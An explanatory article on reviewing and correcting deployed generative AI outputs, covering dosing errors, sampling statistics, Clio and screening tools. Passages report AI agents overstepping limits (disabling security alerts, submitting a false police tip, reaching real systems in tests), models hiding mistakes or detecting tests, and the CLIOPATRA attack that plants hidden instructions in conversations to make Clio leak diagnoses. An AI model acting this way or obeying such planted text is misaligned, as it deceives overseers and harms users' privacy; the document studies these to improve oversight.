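# Reviewing and correcting generative AI outputs after release

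## What output review is and who carries it out

Output review means repeatedly checking what a released generative AI system produces, in order to correct the outputs or the system itself. Generative AI systems, such as chatbots, coding assistants and image generators, produce new text, code, pictures, audio or video on request, and each thing they produce is an output. Companies test these systems before release, and review covers the time afterwards, when the public is using them and nobody picks the questions in advance.

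### A wrong dose, from report to retest

In the summer of 2025, a group of doctors and pharmacologists asked six free chatbots how to dose antibiotics for three invented patients. One was a two-year-old weighing 10 kg, on continuous dialysis after an acute kidney injury. In one answer for this patient, Anthropic's chatbot Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, but the published literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg. The answer also gave the hourly rate as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram, ten times the rate implied by its own daily dose. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) warn that the equations around such an answer can convince a hurried reader that it is correct.

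Suppose a hospital pharmacist received that answer and reported it to the developer, the organisation that trained the model. The developer also keeps a log of the prompt (what the user typed), the output, the model version and the settings. Gathering reports and logs is the first step of the cycle, *collecting*. One bad answer may be a fluke, so the developer runs software over the log to find other answers that contain a dose per kilogram. This step is *screening*, and software does it because nobody can read millions of conversations. Pharmacists then read the answers it finds and mark which doses are wrong and how dangerous each one is (*judging*).

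Suppose they find forty wrong answers, most with a misplaced decimal point in the hourly rate. Engineers rerun and vary the prompts, then *trace* the error to conversions that the model writes out as text without using a calculator. To *correct* it, they might add a standing instruction to use the calculator, block any answer whose two figures disagree, or train the model further on worked conversions. They then *retest* by running the forty prompts again, plus a few hundred that the model used to answer correctly. After releasing the change, they keep screening new logs for the same error.

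A Mayo Clinic team carried out the later steps with a real tool, though on simulated patients and before any release. In *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care*, Bizer, Garcia Valencia and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to recommend doses of tacrolimus, a drug that keeps the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney. Clinicians checked 288 answers against the hospital's protocol and found potentially harmful errors in 13.9% of them. The team then rewrote the prompt, adding stricter checks on the current dose and the cut-off values. When they ran the same cases again, such errors fell to 1.0%.

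However, rounding errors rose from 2.4% to 11.1%. The team considers them clinically irrelevant, and ten of the 32 cases had no correct answer because the protocol called for 3.6 to 3.9 mg of a drug that comes in half-milligram steps. Still, the correction had an unintended effect, which a retest of only the original fault would have missed. The 1.0% also comes from the same cases that guided the rewriting, so results on new cases could well be worse.

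### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Suppose an answer so far reads "the hourly rate is 1", and the next token has a 90% chance of being a decimal point and a 10% chance of being the digit 3. About one user in ten will get a number beginning with 13 where the others get 1.3, and the rest of that answer will follow from the wrong number. Most differences between answers are harmless changes of wording, but *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* explains that a single token can change the meaning. Image generators' outputs also vary, because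 they usually start from random noise and refine it into a picture.

Developers can turn off the random draw by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token, but the answers still differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which an open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

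This happens because computers round numbers as they add, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server changes that order depending on how many requests it is handling together, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Software that kept the order constant made all 1,000 texts identical, although a model can still repeat the same wrong answer. The software was also slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test.

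A chatbot's answers to the same question about medicine doses can vary widely. Hambrick and colleagues each gave one chatbot the same prompts three times, in fresh browser sessions, and measured how far apart the daily doses were as a percentage of the lowest. The average gap was 50% for OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, and 469% for ChatGPT, and the widest gap was 1000%. The trials were few and used versions from mid-2025 that newer models have since overtaken, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that a person asking once would have seen no sign of the variation.

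Outputs also vary because real users word things differently. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes an experiment in which two people presented a chatbot with the same medical emergency. The chatbot advised the one who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" to go to hospital at once. It advised the other, who left that phrase out, to take aspirin and stay home.

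Testing before release can't settle how a system will behave once it is in use. A fault that appears in one answer in 10,000 has about a nine in ten chance of staying hidden through 1,000 test runs. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people consult its chatbot, ChatGPT, about health every day. If each asked one question, the same fault would produce about 4,000 bad answers a day. Testers also don't know all the wordings, documents and tools that users will bring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that some models have detected that they were being tested. Such models may behave differently in use.

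Anyone who sees only test results may expect too much of an update to a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company improves responses to users in mental distress. It defines the harms, measures them, has outside clinicians check the definitions, changes the model and the product, then measures again. On more than 1,000 test conversations about mental health, the share of responses that met the company's standard rose from 27% to 92%, which means undesired responses fell by about 89%. In live traffic, OpenAI estimated that they fell by 65%. The two figures needn't agree, because OpenAI built the test set from deliberately difficult cases.

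### What the developer, the deployer and the user can see and change

The developer has the most control over the model. It can change the model's weights (the numbers set by training) through further rounds of training, called post-training. It can also rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), install an output filter that blocks or replaces an answer before the user sees it, or return users to an earlier version. But the developer often knows the least about what happened after an answer was given, because its logs record what the model produced and not, for example, whether a nurse gave a dose the model suggested.

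A deployer is an organisation that builds someone else's model into a product or uses it in its work, such as a hospital with a dosing assistant. It knows its own users and can often find out what happened after they received an output. It usually can't change the model's weights, but it can change its own system prompt, the reference documents that the model draws on and the filters around it. It can also require sign-off from someone such as a pharmacist, switch to another model or withdraw the product. The Mayo Clinic team was in this position, and its only correction was a new prompt. A deployer also has to cope with the developer's updates, which can change the answers to the same prompt without notice to the people who rely on them.

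The user sees only one conversation but may be the only person who knows the patient. A user can reword the question, ask again, edit the answer, discard it or report it. Reports reach the developer mostly as a thumbs up or down, which produces what *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) calls a "large but shallow pool of feedback". A thumbs-down on the meropenem answer would not have identified the decimal point as the problem.

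For health products, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track the system's stability and any gradual change in its behaviour. Organisations that adopt a professional tool would check whether it is safe in routine clinical use, and those that offer a consumer product would monitor its users' safety. Findings from both the developers and these organisations should go into the next version.

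That depends on them sharing information, which often doesn't happen. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it. Logs may contain personal data that a deployer can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers can also prevent sharing. Employees also use chatbots through private accounts that their employers can't see. In workshops that Rao and colleagues held, one participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

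The roles are different for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A hospital that runs one on its own computers holds the only log of its outputs and can retrain the model itself. The developer doesn't see those outputs. If it later finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a better version but can't recall copies already in use. Some companies both develop and deploy a model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Legal duties can fall on both developers and deployers.

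### Correcting an answer and correcting the system

A pharmacist who spots a misplaced decimal point in a chatbot's answer and writes in the right rate has corrected the output but not the system, so the next person to ask gets a model with the same fault. Regenerating the answer doesn't change the system either. The chatbot samples again from the same probabilities, so if three in ten answers are wrong, the new one has roughly a three in ten chance of being wrong. Correcting the system means changing something that shapes future outputs, whether the weights, the instructions, the reference documents or the filters.

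Some corrections stop an output from reaching later users without fixing similar errors elsewhere. In January 2026 Google removed its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, from certain searches about liver tests. The summaries had listed normal ranges without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, and IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports health professionals' concern that people with serious liver disease could take their results for normal. The removal covered only specific flagged phrases and did not affect other health searches, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). People who later typed the same words no longer saw those summaries, but the removal by itself did not correct a missing age range in a summary about another blood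 test.

When a check happens matters as much as what it checks. Checking an output before the user sees it can prevent harm, but it delays the answer and, if people do the checking, adds work for every answer. A later check causes no delay, but it may catch a wrong dose, for example, only after someone has taken it.

A pilot in Utah uses both full review and sampling. The company Doctronic runs an AI system there that renews prescriptions. Fortune (2026) reported that a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before the system may handle that category alone, and after that the company reviews a random 10% of interactions. Under sampling, about nine in ten wrong renewals would go unread unless a patient or pharmacist complained.

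How much that matters depends on how often the system errs. Doctronic has put its agreement with human clinicians at 99.2%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that during the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The two agreement rates may not measure quite the same thing, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. But the lower rate comes from the pilot itself, and disagreement with one recommendation in eleven is a reason to extend the period in which doctors review recommendations before they take effect. The state has begun an independent review.

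### From watching servers to watching outputs

Engineers monitored live software long before generative AI. By 2008 the industry was settling on DevOps, which combines software development with day-to-day operation and builds automatic checks into both. Engineers usually measured whether a service was up, how fast it responded and how often it returned an error.

Checks for software errors can miss failures in machine learning systems, and the practice of MLOps developed partly to catch them. For example, a fraud detector can return a valid score in milliseconds while its accuracy falls because criminals have changed their habits. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call such cases silent failures in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, since no software error occurs. Teams began to compare incoming data with the training data and, where the true outcome became known later,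 to check the predictions against it.

That scoring is harder for generative systems because a summary or a piece of advice has no single correct version to compare it with. Reviewers instead look at properties such as faithfulness to the source documents, relevance and toxicity. With agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps using other software, reviewers also have to check the steps, because an agent can take an unsafe action and still reach a correct final answer. Participants in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) said they often monitored generative AI by hand because they could not find suitable automated tools.

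In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a review of the field by Rao and colleagues, numbered AI 800-4. They define "post-deployment" as the period after a system goes into at least partial operation, and "monitoring" as any measurement, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and information gathering. The definition covers the AI system and whatever interacts with it directly, but not wider matters such as economic trends. Unlike output review, monitoring in this sense includes measuring servers but does not include correcting faults. The report sorts monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column applies them to the dosing chatbot.

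| Category | What it measures | For a dosing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Are the doses still right after an update? |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Does an answer arrive during a night shift? |
| Human factors | Quality and transparency in people's dealings with the system | Do pharmacists notice a doubtful figure? |
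| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Can someone extract instructions for poisoning? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Do the answers stay within the rules for medical advice? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on human flourishing | Do people put off seeing a doctor? |

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers and expanded the set to 87 by following citations and taking suggestions from workshop participants. It held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. This method identifies what practitioners find difficult but does not test whether any way of monitoring works. The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terms are still "nascent". Participants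 lacked agreed standards, were often unsure what to measure, and in some cases had no plan for responding to anomalies they detected.

Those workshops took place in early 2025, and the review that Naveed and colleagues published in November 2026 suggests that the field has matured little since. Of 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation of it, 24 reported testing it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine reported evaluating it in a live system. Most of the evidence on generative AI came from outside the academic literature and from vendors' claims about their own products.

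## Collecting outputs for review and what a sample can show

Reviewers can only correct the faults they learn about. The developer might learn about the wrong meropenem rate from a log search, a random sample, a pharmacist's complaint or a newspaper article. These sources record different things, and each misses some faults.

### What each source records and misses

A log covers every output that the system stored, including those nobody complained about. It has to keep whole conversations, because a reviewer who sees only "And for a child of 10 kg?" cannot judge the answer. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) found that about half of the elements defining a user's request appeared only in earlier messages. Logs of agents are harder to assemble because an agent's steps may run on several machines and services. Safeguards also limit what a log can show. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*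 notes that blocking a model's actions limits what the company can learn about how the model would behave without the block.

Random samples from the log are the best way to estimate how common a fault is, because chance alone decides what reviewers read. The estimate applies only to the traffic that was sampled. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations that Anthropic drew at random from its Claude.ai chatbot between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The sample excluded Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and before sharing the data the company removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total. The removal did little harm to a study of how people work with a chatbot, but a reviewer looking for dangerous outputs would have lost the conversations most likely to contain them. Reviewers can instead sample only from risky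 topics, such as drug doses, which finds more faults per hour of reading but leaves the rest of the traffic unexamined.

User ratings record whether someone was pleased or annoyed with a particular output. In the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues held, one participant said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. The workshops did not measure response rates, but a difference in those rates can distort the result. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 users are unhappy, and that 10% of them leave a rating, compared with 1% of the others. The developer receives 50 bad ratings and 95 good ones, so 34% of the ratings are bad although only 5% of the users were unhappy. Developers also train models on ratings, which can carry the same skew into later outputs. Ratings can also miss errors, since a nurse who believed the wrong hourly rate might give the answer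 a thumbs up.

Complaints usually contain more detail, and they can come from people who never used the system, such as a patient who received the dose. Many such people won't know a chatbot was involved. Others don't know they can report a fault, or they find the process too much trouble, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system works.

Staff can report what happened after the model answered, which the log does not show. A hospital pharmacist can report that she stopped the dose, or that a colleague gave it. But she has to know where to send the report, and a participant in the NIST workshops said it was still unclear where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Developers also monitor their own staff's use of models. OpenAI found an agent that had switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages, and it interpreted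 that instruction as covering the alerts. Such cases reflect the work OpenAI's researchers do, so they may not be typical of other workplaces.

Outside researchers can repeat a question and compare companies' products, as Hambrick and colleagues did with antibiotic doses, but without the logs they can't tell how many real users encountered the same error. Journalists mostly report on serious or strange cases, so incident databases that rely on news coverage underrepresent routine errors. In September 2026, Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic model behaviour, many of them not yet public. The total isn't a count of harms, because it mixed internal tests with real use and included failed attempts to get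 around safeguards.

### How many outputs reviewers have to read

Suppose a fault occurs in a share *p* of all outputs (its prevalence), and reviewers read *n* outputs chosen at random. Each output is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them are sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Reviewers who read 10,000 outputs have a 9.5% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000. But a service that generated a billion outputs a day would produce 10,000 of these faults daily.

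A sample without faults still gives some information, because it would be unlikely if the fault were common. The highest prevalence *p* reasonably compatible with a clean sample of *n* outputs is the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut for the 95% upper bound the rule of three. The table applies both formulas.

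| Random outputs read | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000,000 fault | Upper bound on prevalence if reviewers find no fault | Daily faults the bound still allows, at a billion outputs a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 95.0% | 25.9% | 0.001% | 10,000 |
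| 3,000,000 | over 99.9% | 95.0% | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

At one minute per output, reading 300,000 outputs takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's full-time work. The result applies only to the version of the model that produced the outputs, so reviewers have to start again after an update.

Measuring how often a fault occurs takes more reading than finding it once. If reviewers found ten faults in a million outputs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 5 and 18 per million. If engineers then made a change that halved the rate, the next million outputs would contain about five faults, but a drop from ten to five could easily happen by chance.

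The formulas also assume that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If reviewers recognise only 80%, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. The formulas further assume that outputs are independent, but 10,000 answers to a hundred people who keep asking similar questions provide less evidence than 10,000 answers to different people. Users and their questions also change. OpenAI notes that shifts in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models, and that a rare failure may take prolonged observation to detect.

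### Sampling where faults are likely

Reviewers can find more faults for the same effort by reading outputs where they expect trouble. In the earlier example, a service produces a billion outputs and 10,000 wrong doses a day. If 1% of its outputs discuss drug doses in detail, they might contain 9,000 of the errors, with the other 1,000 scattered elsewhere, such as in a short story or a translated leaflet. A random sample of 10,000 dosing conversations would then contain nine errors on average, compared with 0.1 in a random sample of the same size from all outputs.

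Reviewers cannot use the faults in such a sample to estimate the error rate of the whole service without correcting for how they chose the sample. Nine errors in 10,000 outputs is a rate of 0.09%, which is 90 times the true rate of 0.001% across all outputs. Multiplying 0.09% by the dosing conversations' 1% share of traffic gives 0.0009%. This estimate is a tenth too low because it omits the 1,000 errors outside those conversations, which the sample could not include.

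The software that picks out the topic adds its own errors. If it recognises dosing questions in English but misses many in Polish, reviewers may conclude that the Polish answers are fine when they have hardly seen any. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get. As a simple precaution, reviewers can spend part of their reading time on a random sample of all outputs, which may turn up a fault nobody had thought to look for.

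*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic used targeted sampling to look for misuse of its chatbot before the 2024 US elections. The company had a model pick out conversations about American politics and voting, grouped them by subject, and sent the suspicious groups to its safety staff. Most of the election-related activity the company then removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit. The topic filter helped staff find breaches but could not show how common they were across the whole service.

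### Forecasting faults too rare to appear

A prompt can produce a sound output on one try and still produce a dangerous one once in a thousand tries. A reviewer who reads only the sound output can't detect that risk. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, recommend running the same prompt many times and counting how often each kind of answer comes up. They acknowledge that the rarest answers may still not appear.

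*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such probabilities to predict failures at a larger scale than the test. It defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model responds to it with a specified behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. This can be estimated by generating many responses and counting how many show the behaviour. Another method, which takes less computation, is to choose a particular harmful sentence and calculate its probability from those the model assigns to each of its tokens. This works even for a sentence that would appear once in a billion responses.

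Their method then looks at the most dangerous queries in the test. Suppose there are 1,000 queries. The method takes the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities and converts each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which stretches out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then

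log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

This is a straight line, so the researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten points and extend the line. The point where *S*(ψ) falls to 1 in 100,000 gives a forecast for the most dangerous query among 100,000.

The individual probabilities also give the chance that at least one of many queries will produce the behaviour, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*) over all the queries. This can be high even if every query looks safe. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

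Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude models from 2024, using queries that another model had written to extract instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their tests of the most dangerous query, 72% were that close, but some missed by far more, which raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of only the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the worse mistake because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

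Even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, a forecast can distinguish a fault that will probably never appear from one that will appear every day. The harder problem is that the test queries and the later queries came from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask and attackers adapt to a model's defences. The researchers did not test either change. Their largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular services handle billions of queries. They suggest drawing test queries from past usage and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. The method also can't find a kind of fault that nobody has thought of, because someone has to name the behaviour in advance.

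### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio, a tool for exploring its chatbot's logs, partly to look for unforeseen problems. It summarises very large numbers of conversations so that staff don't have to read them. The method that Tamkin and colleagues published in December 2024 has five steps.

1. **Summarise.** A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Software adds facts that it can compute directly, such as the number of messages.
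2. **Remove identifying detail.** The model has instructions to leave out private information while it summarises. A message that names a boy and his hospital might become "a parent asks about an antibiotic dose for a child on dialysis".
3. **Cluster.** Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts them into groups. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
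4. **Label.** A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a short description. A further check removes descriptions that still contain private information.
5. **Inspect.** Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones. Analysts browse them on a map and can colour them by language, for example, or by how often the chatbot refused.

To test the sorting, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects it already knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81.

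Some abuse is visible only across many conversations. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and removed them. Comparing Clio's groups of conversations with the company's automatic safety flags also exposed errors in the flagging.

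Clio is less suited to finding wrong answers. In the dosing chatbot example, forty answers had a faulty dose. If the minimum group size were fifty conversations, Clio would drop a group made up of only those forty. More probably, they would be part of a larger group about antibiotic dosing, with a label that didn't mention a misplaced decimal point. Clio could lead pharmacists to the right conversations, but they would still have to check the doses. Tamkin and colleagues say that the tool is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a pattern is absent. They treat its results as leads, and Anthropic took no automatic action against accounts based on a group alone.

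### Privacy and detail

The details that help a reviewer judge an answer can also identify the patient. A child's weight, illness and treatment are relevant to a dose, and in a small town they may point to one family. Deleting names isn't enough, because unusual wording or a rare combination of facts can still reveal who someone is. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* concludes that organisations have to restrict access to conversation logs and keep less data.

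Clio's privacy protections leave particulars out of the summaries and drop groups below a size limit. Users have less privacy in safety investigations, where Anthropic switches off the size limit and the final check of the descriptions, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Without these changes, it could not act against the people responsible.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed how an outsider might defeat Clio's protections. Suppose the attacker knows a person's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis. The attacker sends the chatbot a batch of messages repeating those facts, so that Clio will probably group them with the person's real conversation. The messages also contain hidden instructions telling Clio's models to copy the text unchanged and reveal the diagnosis in the group's description. The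 batch is one message short of the minimum group size, so Clio keeps the group only if the real conversation joins it. The attacker then looks for the diagnosis in the published description.

In tests on a local copy of Clio, with invented medical conversations mixed into real public ones, the attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it named one. Clio's final privacy check failed to catch major leaks. The attack worked on fewer people as the number of conversations grew. On the live service, an attacker might have to insert a very large number of messages, possibly millions, for enough of them to be analyzed. Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring further filters and access limits.

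The dispute became more pressing in August 2026, when Anthropic described a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published some of the resulting group descriptions. The company reported that outside auditors had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers who plant conversations, and that publishing the descriptions gives such attackers a reason to try and a way to see the result. They do not show that anyone has done this, but their experiment shows that adding more model-based checks does not guarantee privacy.

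A mathematical guarantee of privacy is possible, but it leaves reviewers with less to read. *Urania* (2025) describes a system with differential privacy, meaning that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any published result. The system does this by reporting only keywords that many conversations share. From a list such as "antibiotic, child, dialysis", a pharmacist could learn which subject to examine but not what users were asking about it. Clio's fuller descriptions are more helpful, but their richness makes a formal guarantee difficult, according to Tamkin and colleagues.

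### What developers publish

Most of what developers have published from these tools is about how people use chatbots. Anthropic's material includes studies of education and economic patterns, and the 2026 sample of nearly 250,000 conversations. Developers have published fewer figures on faults, such as OpenAI's estimate for users in mental distress.

Anthropic has also published fault rates for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of that model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), gives the results of automated monitoring. The model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Clear dishonesty and unauthorised data transfers each occurred in fewer than 0.0002%. By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below 0.0002% takes at least 1.5 million random completions, even if none of them contains the fault. The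 figures also depend on what the monitoring software classified as dishonest. If it caught half of the cases, the true rate would be twice the reported rate.

OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour in September 2026. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, the company cautioned that these were individual cases and did not measure how often such behaviour occurs. One report did include rates from training. Monitors found that 2.15% of the working summaries they checked for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra, contained instructions the model had written to itself to hide mistakes or other bad behaviour. Rates may differ after release, when the tasks and safeguards are different.

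OpenAI compares models by taking past conversations, removing identifying details, and having each model continue them from the same point, so that changes in user traffic don't affect the comparison. If the task involves an agent, another language model simulates the responses of the software the agent uses. The agent may detect inconsistencies in the simulation and behave differently as a result.

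### What no central reviewer sees

All of these methods need access to the outputs, which the developer of an open-weight model lacks when others run it. Some users retrain the model to produce material that the original would not. A participant in the NIST workshops cited child sexual abuse material as an example and said many organisations were not monitoring for it.

Some customers of hosted models have contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their data. Anthropic excludes certain organisations with such agreements even from Clio's safety investigations, and the usage figures that Tamkin and colleagues published leave out all business customers. A hospital may have good reason to protect its patients' data this way, but the developer then can't look for dosing errors in some of the places where doctors are most likely to act on them.

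When employees use AI through private accounts, the information a reviewer would need is split between the developer and the employer. If a nurse asks about a dose on her own phone, the developer may have the conversation, but it appears among millions of consumer questions with nothing to show that it involved a hospital patient. The hospital knows about the patient but has no record of the question.

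Other harms don't show in any single output. Suppose the dosing chatbot recommended the upper end of the acceptable range for every elderly patient. A pharmacist could approve each answer, and only a comparison of thousands would reveal that elderly patients were getting too much of the drug. Someone can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and put them to several companies' chatbots. Clio can sometimes find a pattern across many accounts on one service, but no company has the logs of all the others.

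### How long a fault can sit in a log

Even a developer that holds the complete record may take months to find a fault in it. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. The tip was false, and no customer had asked for it. The model was working through an automated Anthropic process in which it made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

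Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police already had the tip in their records, but their system had marked it as spam and nobody had forwarded it to investigators, so they learned about it only when Anthropic called. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic ended the automated process and added a further check for future tests.

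None of the usual obstacles to collecting outputs applied here. No customer's privacy limited the search, and the model was running in Anthropic's own process. The tip did no known damage, but only because a spam filter happened to stop it.

Other delays in 2026 were similar. Anthropic found that Claude models had reached real systems on the internet during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* indicates how much material such a search can involve. OpenAI was faster in two of the cases it reported in September, discovering them after 10 and 22 days.

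Such delays let a common fault produce many wrong outputs. If a chatbot gave 10,000 wrong doses a day and nobody noticed for 72 days, it would have given 720,000 before anyone began to correct it.

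## Automatic screening of outputs

Nobody can read a complete log, so screening software processes every output and picks out a small share for a closer look.

A chatbot might produce a million outputs, of which 100 could lead someone to take or give a dangerous amount of a medicine. Many of the others look similar, including correct doses for nurses, leaflets about overdoses and crime stories with poisonings. Screening software has to find the 100 without flagging too many of the rest. To do this, developers mainly use word and pattern lists, trained classifiers, model judges and probes.

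### How each check works

The simplest check is software that searches each output for listed words, such as "overdose", or for patterns, such as a number followed by "mg/kg", and flags every match. The software can also do arithmetic on the numbers it finds. In the meropenem answer, a rule that multiplied the hourly rate by the child's weight and by 24 would have exposed the contradiction with the daily dose. It would not have revealed that the daily dose was also too low, because that takes knowledge of the drug. A word list flags the leaflet along with the dangerous advice, and it misses any wording that nobody included. Matching works better when the target is a fixed text, as when developers look for passages copied from protected works.

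A classifier is a model that scores an output for one property, such as the probability that it is harmful. It learns from examples that people or another model have labelled. In a simple version, an embedding model like the one in Clio turns each text into a list of numbers, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and the classifier computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

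Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until most harmful examples score near 1 and most sound ones near 0. A new output with *z* = 3 scores 0.95, and one with *z* = −3 scores 0.05. The calculation takes so little computing that a developer can run it on every output. But the scores depend on the training examples, so if all the dangerous advice in them was about painkillers, the classifier may give a low score to dangerous advice about insulin.

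A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. The criteria define the fault, with examples and exceptions, and the judge is usually also given the conversation that led to the output. Here the criteria might classify an answer as harmful if someone who followed it could receive a dangerous dose, and exempt warnings about overdoses. Staff can rewrite the criteria without collecting new training examples, and a judge can use context that a word list misses. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that researchers turned to model judges because grading by people is slow and expensive. But a judge costs far more to run than a small classifier. Its verdicts can also vary because language models sample their words at random, so developers may run it several times and take the majority verdict.

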